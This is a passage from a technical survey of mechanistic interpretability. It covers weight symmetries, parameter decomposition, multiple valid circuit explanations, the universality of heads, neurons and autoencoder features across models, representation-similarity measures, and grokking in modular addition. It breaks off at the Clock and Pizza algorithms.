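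Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is informal and covers only the prompts they chose, so it doesn't mean they understand a quarter of the model. They published successful cases, which they call a biased sample, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They present the cases as existence proofs. For example, the Dallas experiment shows that the model can reason in two steps on at least one prompt, but not how often it does so.

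### What the value of one weight can tell us

So far the researchers have mostly intervened on activations. The value of a single weight can change without changing what the network computes, so weights may not be a firmer basis for facts about a network, even though they stay fixed whatever the input.

Take a hidden unit with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3. Given an input x, it adds 3 × max(0, 2x) to the next layer. A unit with weights 4 and 1.5 adds 1.5 × max(0, 4x), which is the same number for every x. In general, for an incoming weight w, a bias b, an outgoing weight v and any positive number c:

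v × max(0, wx + b) = (v/c) × max(0, cwx + cb)

The two versions of the unit compare as follows:

| Fact about the unit | Weights 2 and 3 | Weights 4 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation when x = 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Contribution to the next layer when x = 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Product of the two weights | 6 | 6 |
| Fall in the contribution if the incoming weight becomes 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Rise in the contribution if the incoming weight grows by 10% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
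| Rise in the contribution if the incoming weight grows by 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

The answer to a question about the unit's "largest weight", or about the effect of adding 1 to a weight, therefore differs between the rescaled versions. Rescaling preserves the sign of each weight and the absence of a connection, because zero times c is still zero. It also preserves the ratios between a unit's incoming weights, which is why the striped pattern of a Gabor filter is meaningful although its overall strength may not be.

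This rescaling is exact for ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), but it generally fails for the smoother functions in many language models. With either kind of function, the hidden units in a layer can be reordered, like attention heads, without changing the output, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. The number in "unit 17" is therefore only a label, but a description of the unit's connections still identifies it after reordering.

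Networks that compute the same function can differ in how they learn. Under plain gradient descent, the product of a unit's two weights changes at a rate proportional to the sum of their squares. That sum is 13 for the first version and 18.25 for the second, so a small training step on the same example would change the second version's product about 40% more.

Some individual weights still matter a great deal. In 2024, Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported that removing a single weight could leave a language model unable to produce sensible text. They found these "super weights" in several models. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) includes an experiment on how consistent super weights are across six models. Super weights lie in an MLP's output matrix. In many current models, rescaling a super weight's unit could make the weight smaller, but removing it would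 do just as much damage. Unlike the weight's size, the damage is therefore a fact about the network that doesn't depend on how the unit is scaled.

Even so, the damage shows only that the model depends on the weight. The 2026 paper also reports failed attempts to adapt a model by training only its 100 to 8,192 largest candidate super weights and freezing everything else. Evidently, a weight can be essential to what a model already does without being a good one to train when teaching the model something new.

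### Splitting the weights into larger parts

Single weights may simply be too small a unit. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) try to find better ones by splitting each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each term, called a subcomponent, detects one direction in the layer's input (v) and writes along one direction in its output (u). Infinitely many such sums give the same matrix, so the method looks for one in which the network needs only a few terms for any one input.

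To do this, a small auxiliary network estimates the importance of each subcomponent for each input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its estimated importance and 1, so less important subcomponents can shrink more, and one with importance 0 can disappear. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the estimates to minimise the difference between the subcomponents' sum and the original weights, the change in the network's output after the random shrinking, and the total importance. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) had introduced the general approach a few months earlier, but its method needed a full-sized copy of the network's weights for each component.

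The 2025 experiments used toy networks. One had to pass five input features through two dimensions and reconstruct them. The researchers allowed 20 subcomponents for its weight matrix, and the method used five, each almost identical to the weights for one feature. Another network used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, and the method split its incoming weights into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. The earlier method had divided the outgoing weights into 100 parts, while the new one treated them as a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the new answer and give reasons, but they had been unsure what to expect, so the toy network provided no independent check on this point.

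Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a revised method to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The main change was to add an adversary, so that as well as shrinking unimportant subcomponents at random, the method searches for the combination of reductions that most damages the output. The researchers explain the need for this with a deliberately bad decomposition. It has a separate component for each training text, which produces the right output for that text while all the others are declared unimportant. The outputs would match perfectly, but the components would amount to a lookup table and reveal nothing about how the network works. Requiring the output to stay the same under any combination of these reductions rules this out, because the invented components would interfere with one another.

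The method produced about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position in the text. With only the subcomponents judged to have some importance, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 11.8% of its training. The decomposition was also only partly robust to the adversary. The divergence between the original and altered outputs, which is zero when they match, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness is desirable, since an adversary can exploit random noise in parts that hardly matter, but they expect better methods to achieve much more robustness than this.

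Their results for attention complicate the example of the previous-token head. In their model, several heads jointly attend to the preceding token, and a typical subcomponent in an attention layer spans more than one head. A researcher can still measure how much a given head attends to the preceding token, but if the computation is divided this way, the head may be the wrong unit for explaining it. Hu and colleagues' first principle is meant to allow for that possibility.

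The researchers also changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing a single subcomponent. They have not yet explained how subcomponents interact where the network applies its nonlinear functions, so they have candidate parts but no full account of how those parts work together.

### When many explanations fit

The bad decomposition is an extreme case of a wider problem, which is that the field's usual tests may not pick out a single explanation of a network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could do this by computing "A or B, but not both", or by checking separately for "A without B" and "B without A" and combining the answers.

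The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly with the rest of the network removed. The units in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 interpretations in all. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for units whose activations matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. Changing an activation had to affect the output exactly as changing the corresponding step would. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

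The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. This offers some hope of fewer interpretations in language models, which have to do many things with the same weights. However, in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers.

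One reply is that the tests were too easy. A circuit could pass the first search just by giving the right answers, and the smaller circuit for indirect objects had also done well on a test of that kind before failing a stricter one. The researchers agree that stricter criteria could help, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states or to give causal grounds for ignoring some of them. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since having one more unit hardly refutes a rival explanation. The reply is also weaker against the 159 matches, which had already passed an intervention test.

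Another reply is that explanations don't have to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different things but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues accept that having several explanations may be harmless if the aim is to predict or control a network. But it is a serious problem for someone who wants to know which algorithm the network really uses.

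Researchers can still aim for facts about specific weights despite this result, if they are careful about what they claim. "Removing these three heads lowers the logit difference by 5%" is a fact about GPT-2 small under a stated procedure, and any correct explanation must be consistent with it. To claim "this is the algorithm GPT-2 small uses", researchers also need evidence against the alternatives, and they can't list all of them for a network of that size.

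The last objection is that the XOR networks are tiny and language models may be different. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why it would.

### One model in the evidence, many in the title

Taking apart one network supports claims about that network, and paper titles vary in how closely they reflect this. Wang and colleagues name GPT-2 small in their full title. Lindsey and colleagues use "a Large Language Model" in theirs, and say in the text that they suspect similar mechanisms exist elsewhere but cannot guarantee it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* sounds more general, although its main analysis covers one four-layer model.

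In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a paper with a more ambitious title, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used a technique called the Jacobian lens to find representations that a model is ready to put into words, which they collectively call the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for reasoning and report.

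The title makes a claim about language models in general, but Anthropic's summary describes experiments on Claude. When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost what the company calls "higher-order cognitive functions". The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discussed the work with one of the team while it was in progress. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describes a discovery made in "a large language model", in the singular. Claude is a family of models, so anyone making a claim about Claude also needs to specify which models they mean.

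According to these descriptions, the evidence comes from a single developer's models. It could support a firm conclusion about the models tested, and it gives researchers a reason to look for a J-space in others. *J-Space*, a tutorial on the Hugging Face website, goes a little further by reproducing a small example with the Jacobian lens on an open model. To extend the main claim to that model, researchers would also have to disable its J-space and check whether it stays fluent but loses the ability to reason through intermediate steps.

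## Evidence from comparing separately trained networks

The circuit for indirect objects described above is in GPT-2 small. Whether researchers find a similar circuit in other models depends on which models they examine and what they count as a match.

### Designing a comparison

A researcher first has to decide which population of models a claim covers and what to vary within it. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) note in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that models can differ in seed, size, architecture, training procedure, and the amount, order and content of their training data. They assume that a new seed is the smallest of these changes, so a part that fails to recur across seeds is unlikely to recur across larger changes. Comparing seeds therefore gives a rough upper limit on universality. Claims about other sizes or model families also require samples of models from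 those sizes or families.

Researchers should decide what counts as "the same" before comparing networks, since almost any two networks resemble each other in some respect. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish between networks that give the same outputs, follow the same algorithm, represent the same information, or contain parts that do the same specialised job. Two networks that follow the same algorithm could still divide the work differently among their parts.

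A comparison between networks needs a chance baseline. The best match for a neuron among 100,000 neurons in another model will look fairly good even if the two models have nothing in common. Researchers can repeat the search where no real match can exist and check how much better the original match is.

### Five ways for two parts to correspond

Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" along which a finding about one model could hold for another:

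| Axis | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Function | Every model in the population has a head that attends to the preceding token |
| Position | These heads sit about halfway through the layers |
| Development | They appear after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Relation | They pass information to a particular type of head in a later layer |
| Configuration | Their weights occupy the same region of the space of possible weights |

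He thinks two parts must have the same function to count as doing the same thing, and that this is probably the only requirement. Agreement on the other axes strengthens the case that they match, and disagreement can be informative. For example, if the same kind of head appears early in one model and late in another, researchers can ask which difference between the models delayed it.

### Previous-token heads across seeds

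To test the axes of position and development, Trott looked for previous-token heads in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. He examined each of these 36 instances at 16 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. At each checkpoint he ran the model on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a sentence of n tokens, he scored head h by

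R_h = [A_h(2,1) + A_h(3,2) + … + A_h(n,n−1)] / (n − 1)

where A_h(i,j) is the share of attention that the head gives to token j when processing token i. In a four-token sentence, a head that gives the preceding token shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 scores 0.8. Trott then followed the highest-scoring head in each model through training.

Models of all four sizes developed strong attention to the preceding token around training step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to every model accounted for 95% of the variation in the top scores. Larger models developed the attention slightly earlier, increased it more steeply and reached a higher peak. The correlation between two models' curves averaged 0.99 for models of the same size trained from different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

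These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly. The checkpoints are also far apart. Pythia has none between steps 512 and 1,000, and Trott used only four after step 1,000, so he could have missed differences of several hundred steps between seeds.

The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Results across model sizes showed some sign of a peak in the middle layers but little consistency beyond that. When Trott instead scored heads by the ratio of attention on the preceding token to attention on the current one, the timing results held up but the position results changed, so the evidence about position depends more on the choice of measure. He studied only where the heads attend and did not ablate them,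 so his experiment does not show whether the models use them in the same way.

Nine seeds are a small sample. If all nine seeds of one size form a previous-token head, the probability p that a new seed fails to form one could still be as high as about 28%, at 95% confidence. At that value of p, the probability of nine successes in a row, (1 − p)⁹, is 5%. Bringing the limit below 1% would take 299 successes without a failure. Pooling all 36 instances lowers the limit to about 8%, but only if the failure rate is the same at every size. None of these figures applies to models built from another recipe.

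### Induction heads

Induction heads continue repeated sequences. They rely on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds to each position information about the token before it. When a text that has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" reaches "Mrs" again, the induction head can use this information to find the position after the first "Mrs" and copy the token there, "Dursley". Induction heads in different models are therefore alike in how they depend on another head, as well as in what they do.

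*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identified induction heads by running models on a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of itself. To count as an induction head, a head must attend from each repeated token to the token that followed it the first time, and its output must raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, a head can't meet these criteria by memorising common phrases.

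"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. They never formed in ordinary one-layer models, which have no earlier layer to supply the information about preceding tokens that the heads need. The explanation of how the heads work predicts this exception, which strengthens the case for a general law.

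In the same stretch of training, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the average loss at the 50th token of a text minus the average loss at the 500th. This difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 corresponds to giving the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5).

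To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the team changed the architecture so that heads could also match against information about the token before each position. This let a single layer form an induction head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning too, and deeper models developed it sooner. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated nearly all of their in-context learning. The team had no ablations for its largest models and calls the evidence there correlational. Something else that developed at the same time, such as a general ability to combine heads across layers, might explain the improvement.

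Later work casts doubt on the extension to larger models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Each test prompt contained ten worked examples of a task, followed by a new question.

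Induction heads and function-vector heads overlap a little, and each type tends to score fairly high on the other's test, so removing the top induction heads can also remove some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore spared the top heads of one type when ablating the other. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then hurt accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads greatly reduced it. In the smallest model, removing either type had similar effects.

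Part of the disagreement is about what in-context learning means. On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million weights, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Induction heads are among the best-supported examples of a part that recurs across networks, but models of different sizes rely on them to different degrees for learning from examples. Yin and Steinhardt regard this as evidence against strong forms of universality. They also found that many function-vector heads began training as induction heads, while none changed in the other direction.

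### The same algorithm with different heads

An attention head can change what it does even after a model has learned a task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, using checkpoints from across 300 billion tokens of training. The tasks included indirect object identification and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each model and checkpoint, they used an automatic method to estimate the importance of every connection, then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

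In the model with 160 million weights, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Another head, which helped the model continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost that role near the end of training just as a head in layer 11 took it up. A list of the heads in the model's circuit would therefore have gone out of date, even though the model's performance stayed roughly level throughout.

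The algorithm appeared more stable. Tigges and colleagues worked out how the 160-million-weight model identifies indirect objects at the end of training, then measured how much each step of that algorithm contributed at other checkpoints and in larger models. For each step, they divided the effect of disabling that step's heads by the effect of disabling every head that could have played the same part. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly favour the right name.

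These figures show that the steps matter across models, but a share of 50% means that larger models could also use steps the smaller model lacks. The larger models used duplicate-token heads, unlike the 160-million-weight model. In GPT-2, heads that lower the score of repeated names work against the right answer, whereas similar heads in Pythia help by lowering the score of the wrong name.

All the Pythia models have the same training data and a common design. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions. Small networks can learn different algorithms even for a task as simple as modular addition.

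### Individual neurons

Comparing neurons is a stricter test, because a match requires two individual neurons to respond to the same inputs. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random seeds, keeping the design and training data the same to give universality the best chance. They calculated the correlation, over 100 million tokens, between the activations of every neuron in one model and every neuron in each of the others.

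For the baseline, they replaced the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of those neurons. If individual neurons have no special status, the mixtures should provide equally good matches. A neuron's excess correlation is

average over the other four models of (best match with a neuron − best match with a random mixture)

A neuron whose best matches average 0.75, compared with 0.20 for the mixtures, has an excess of 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, and acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the model they examined, about 1.3%, qualified. The share was similar in the Pythia model with 160 million weights, but was 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

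The universal neurons tend to be inactive on most text and to respond strongly to something specific, such as medical text or a comma in the preceding token. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that more than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints. It also found that removing these neurons significantly raised the loss, so the models use them even though they are a small minority.

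The models could represent the same things despite the low percentage. If one network represents a property with a single neuron and another represents it with a combination of twenty, a comparison of single neurons would miss the match.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such combinations. But training an autoencoder also starts from a random seed, so before comparing features between two language models, researchers need to know whether two autoencoders trained on the same model learn the same features.

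Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a Pythia model, changing only the seed. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, and each feature had one direction for detecting it and another for writing it back into the activations. An algorithm paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one to make their directions as similar as possible, matching the detecting directions and the writing directions separately. The researchers measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

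Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% in larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. Many unshared features still had clear interpretations, so a single autoencoder probably misses some intelligible features. Autoencoders that penalise the total activation of their features had more features in common than "TopK" ones, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model really uses.

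In a larger experiment, reported in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match, again requiring a cosine of at least 0.7 but comparing only the writing directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These results can't be compared directly with the earlier 42%, because the models, layers, autoencoder sizes and matching rules all differed.

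Removing stable features raised the loss much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features were active less often. As a control, they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically written explanations of this untrained model's features could still score highly, but few of the features reappeared across seeds, so a convincing description of a feature is weak evidence that another run would find it.

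The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they occupied much the same part, or subspace, of the activation space in every run. Similarly, two maps can cover the same flat field with grids turned at different angles. To check that this could explain unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane within a 32-dimensional space. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Real features can therefore be unstable, though the researchers do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises in this way.

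Both experiments compare autoencoders trained on the same language model. They show that a feature that seems to be missing from a second language model may be missing only from that run of the autoencoder. Anyone comparing features between models has to first subtract the disagreement between autoencoder runs, or compare subspaces instead.

### Comparing whole representations

Researchers can also compare networks without matching any of their parts. Here, a network's representation of an input is the list of activations it computes at some layer. Two networks may have lists of different lengths, with no correspondence between the entries, but researchers can still test whether both networks treat the same inputs as similar.

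One measure, mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN), takes each input and finds the k other inputs whose representations are closest to it in each network. For n inputs,

mKNN = (1/n) × Σᵢ |Nₐ(i) ∩ N_b(i)| / k

where Nₐ(i) and N_b(i) are the sets of nearest neighbours of input i in networks A and B, and the vertical bars count the inputs in both sets. In this invented example, each network represents five words by a single number, and k is 2:

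| Word | Value in A | Value in B | Neighbours in A | Neighbours in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 30 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 1 |
| dog | 1 | 20 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 1 |
| horse | 3 | 0 | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| car | 10 | 100 | bus, horse | bus, cat | 0.5 |
| bus | 12 | 150 | car, horse | car, cat | 0.5 |

The score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.8, even though the distances differ greatly. Unrelated representations would score k/(n − 1) on average by chance, which is 0.5 here, so 0.8 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, the chance level is about 0.01.

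This measure became prominent through the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text. Among other evidence, they found that more capable language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

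*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that much of this trend came from the effect of model size on similarity scores. Many measures use the distances or similarities between all pairs of inputs. One of the most common, centred kernel alignment (CKA), gives higher scores to unrelated representations as they get wider, meaning they have more activations per input. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, which gives them more chances of a high score.

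Their correction shuffles the pairing of inputs, so that the caption of one picture goes with another picture, and recalculates the score many times. When the reported figure is the best match among layers, they take the best match after each shuffle too. If τ is the score that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time, the calibrated score is

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

for a measure whose maximum is 1. A raw score s of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125.

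Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original comparison with 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis because models with identical distances between inputs would also have identical neighbours, but models with identical neighbours could still have different distances.

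The correction weakens the evidence for convergence in overall geometry but doesn't rule convergence out, because a correlation of 0.45 is still above zero. The contrast between measures is also hard to interpret. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in whether they look at nearby or distant inputs. When Gröger and colleagues restricted CKA to short distances, it showed no alignment after calibration, which suggests that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. The question remains unsettled, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes four studies that applied different criteria to the same models and reached conflicting conclusions.

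Agreement about neighbours also says little about mechanisms. Two networks could place "cat" near "dog" after computing the positions in quite different ways.

### Comparing interpretations without stating them

To show that two models use the same algorithm, researchers would usually work out both algorithms and compare them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to avoid the laborious first step. They call two models interpretively equivalent on a task if the same interpretation (a short description of the algorithm) fits both.

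Many different networks can implement one algorithm, just as many programs can implement the same sorting method. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if and only if all their possible implementations are equivalent. A researcher can therefore compare sets of implementations without writing down either algorithm. The method perturbs the networks and compares the resulting representations. If two models share an interpretation, suitable changes to one should make its representations look like the other's. Sun and Toneva count two models as using the same algorithm if their representations can't be reliably told apart across such changes.

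Sun and Toneva first tried the method on a toy task with hand-designed algorithms known to differ, and it separated them. On indirect object identification, it put GPT-2 models of different sizes in one group and Pythia models in another. Tigges and colleagues likewise found much the same algorithm across Pythia sizes, but the heads that suppress names differed from those in GPT-2. A claim about how "language models" do this task may therefore need to be limited, for example to one model family.

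Researchers could save effort by interpreting a small model in detail and then using the test to check whether a larger one is equivalent. The test can't identify the shared algorithm, though, and a result for one task may not hold for another. It also compares representations, so some of the uncertainty about how to measure their similarity may apply to it.

### Which descriptions recur

Across separately trained networks, a part's function and the rough time it forms have recurred more reliably than its exact position or individual neurons and autoencoder features. The broad steps of an algorithm also seem to persist within a model family. Timing can still differ in its details. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared models trained from four random seeds and found very similar large-scale structure, but one prominent part of that structure developed through different stages in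 different models.

The criteria may explain some of this pattern. Many slightly different heads can qualify as attending to the preceding token, whereas a universal neuron's activations have to correlate closely with those of its counterparts over 100 million tokens. Looser descriptions are easier to match but give researchers less information about any one network.

The choice of models limits all these results. Publicly available models are an unrepresentative sample of the networks people could build, and they are not independent of one another. Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models include seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2, so for a claim about model families they are closer to three observations than to 12. Even if the three families were a random sample, a finding that held in all three could still fail in up to about 63% of families, at 95% confidence.

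## Evidence from experiments on training

Many transformers form previous-token heads and induction heads at similar points in training, but comparing the finished models can't show why. To find out, researchers have to change the training and check whether these heads still form. Some also argue that the best explanation of a network is its training procedure, because the procedure is much simpler than the network.

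### The code and the weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, which hold its knowledge of many kinds of object. The code is far easier to understand than the weights. They think that, at least so far, people can only meaningfully understand a system through a compact description of it. They therefore recommend describing a network by its objective, learning rule and architecture. They suspect the same is true of brains, whose rules of development and learning may be much simpler than the connections that result.

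An intermediate description might also be compact. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking each molecule, and many neuroscientists hope for something similar. Lillicrap and Kording doubt the analogy holds. Temperature is useful because most details of the molecules' motion don't affect the pressure, but many more details may matter in a network that can tell thousands of objects apart.

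Ierusalem and Senin (2019), in *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, reply that someone can understand a network's code without understanding the network. A programmer can usually trace the effects of a mistake in ordinary code, but often not those of a mistake in a network's architecture. Their manuscript is a short list of numbered propositions with little supporting argument, but the objection is a good one, because a reader can't tell from the code whether a particular network confuses wolves with huskies.

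The recipe is also less compact than the code, because it includes the training data. The Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or more than 100 tokens per weight. The code, data and random seed together determine the weights, but in practice the only way to find the weights is to run the training, which produces the same unexplained weights again. Knowing the recipe is therefore a form of general knowledge that applies to every network the recipe could produce, but doesn't explain how two of them differ.

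### Explaining parts by their history

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, makes a related argument that still treats the parts of a network as central. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she says that most researchers ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way. She compares this to evolutionary biology, in which an animal's history can explain a trait that looks puzzling or misleading in the living animal.

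Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) lists several ways a network's training history can matter. A part may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it was useful early in training but no longer is. It may have formed only because another part formed first. Two parts may compete, so that a network that relies on one develops the other less. Or a part may be a side effect of training that never had a use.

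One of Saphra's examples comes from image classifiers, in which some neurons respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. She told Quanta that performance improved when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training. A neuron's strong response to one class therefore doesn't show that the network needs it. Ablating the neurons after training would have been a different test, because the rest of the network would already have adapted to them.

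Saphra recommends repeating any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints. She doesn't claim that this is always necessary. Researchers can establish that a neuron responds to some property without knowing how it developed during training. Questions about causes still require intervention, even when researchers have observed training. The advice is also hard to follow for commercial models, because companies rarely release checkpoints and even more rarely release several training runs.

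### How one network adds

Modular addition has become the main test of these ideas because researchers can retrain the networks with little compute and analyse them in detail. In modular addition, sums start again from zero at a fixed number, called the modulus, as hours do on a 24-hour clock. With modulus 7, 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and tested the network on the rest. It soon gave the right answer for every training pair but still failed on the others. It learned to add the unseen pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

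The team found that the network treats numbers as angles. For a modulus P and a frequency k, it represents a number a by the cosine and sine of w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/P. With modulus 7 and frequency 1, this places the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, about 51.4° apart. The network then combines the cosines and sines of the two inputs. If θ stands for the angle w_k a and φ for the angle w_k b, it uses the identities

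cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

sin(θ + φ) = sin θ cos φ + cos θ sin φ

This amounts to adding the angles. The number 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their sum, 462.9°, is a full turn plus 102.9°, which is the position of 2. The network then gives each possible answer c a logit of roughly

logit(c) = Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

where α_k is the strength of frequency k. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For 5 + 4 with modulus 7, and with every strength set to 1, the logits are:

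| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone puts 2 ahead of its neighbours by only 0.38. Adding frequency 2 increases the lead to 1.60, because the two waves peak together only at the right answer. The real network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

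Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm partly by reading weights. They multiplied together the weight matrices that lead from the MLP's neurons to the logits, and found that the product consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the size of the original matrix. The formula for the logits accounted for 95% of their variation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%, evidently because the other components had been adding noise.

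The network has more than 220,000 weights, but a few lines of trigonometry and five frequencies describe most of what they do. This shows that a trained network can have a compact description. Researchers found this one by studying the weights and could not have read it from the training code. The result is only a limited reply to Lillicrap and Kording, because the task follows a one-line rule and nobody knows a comparably short rule for recognising a dog.

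### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results with other numbers of layers, other prime moduli and other amounts of data. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that networks with a similar structure often learn a different algorithm. The paper calls the addition of angles the Clock and the alternative the Pizza.

A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle:

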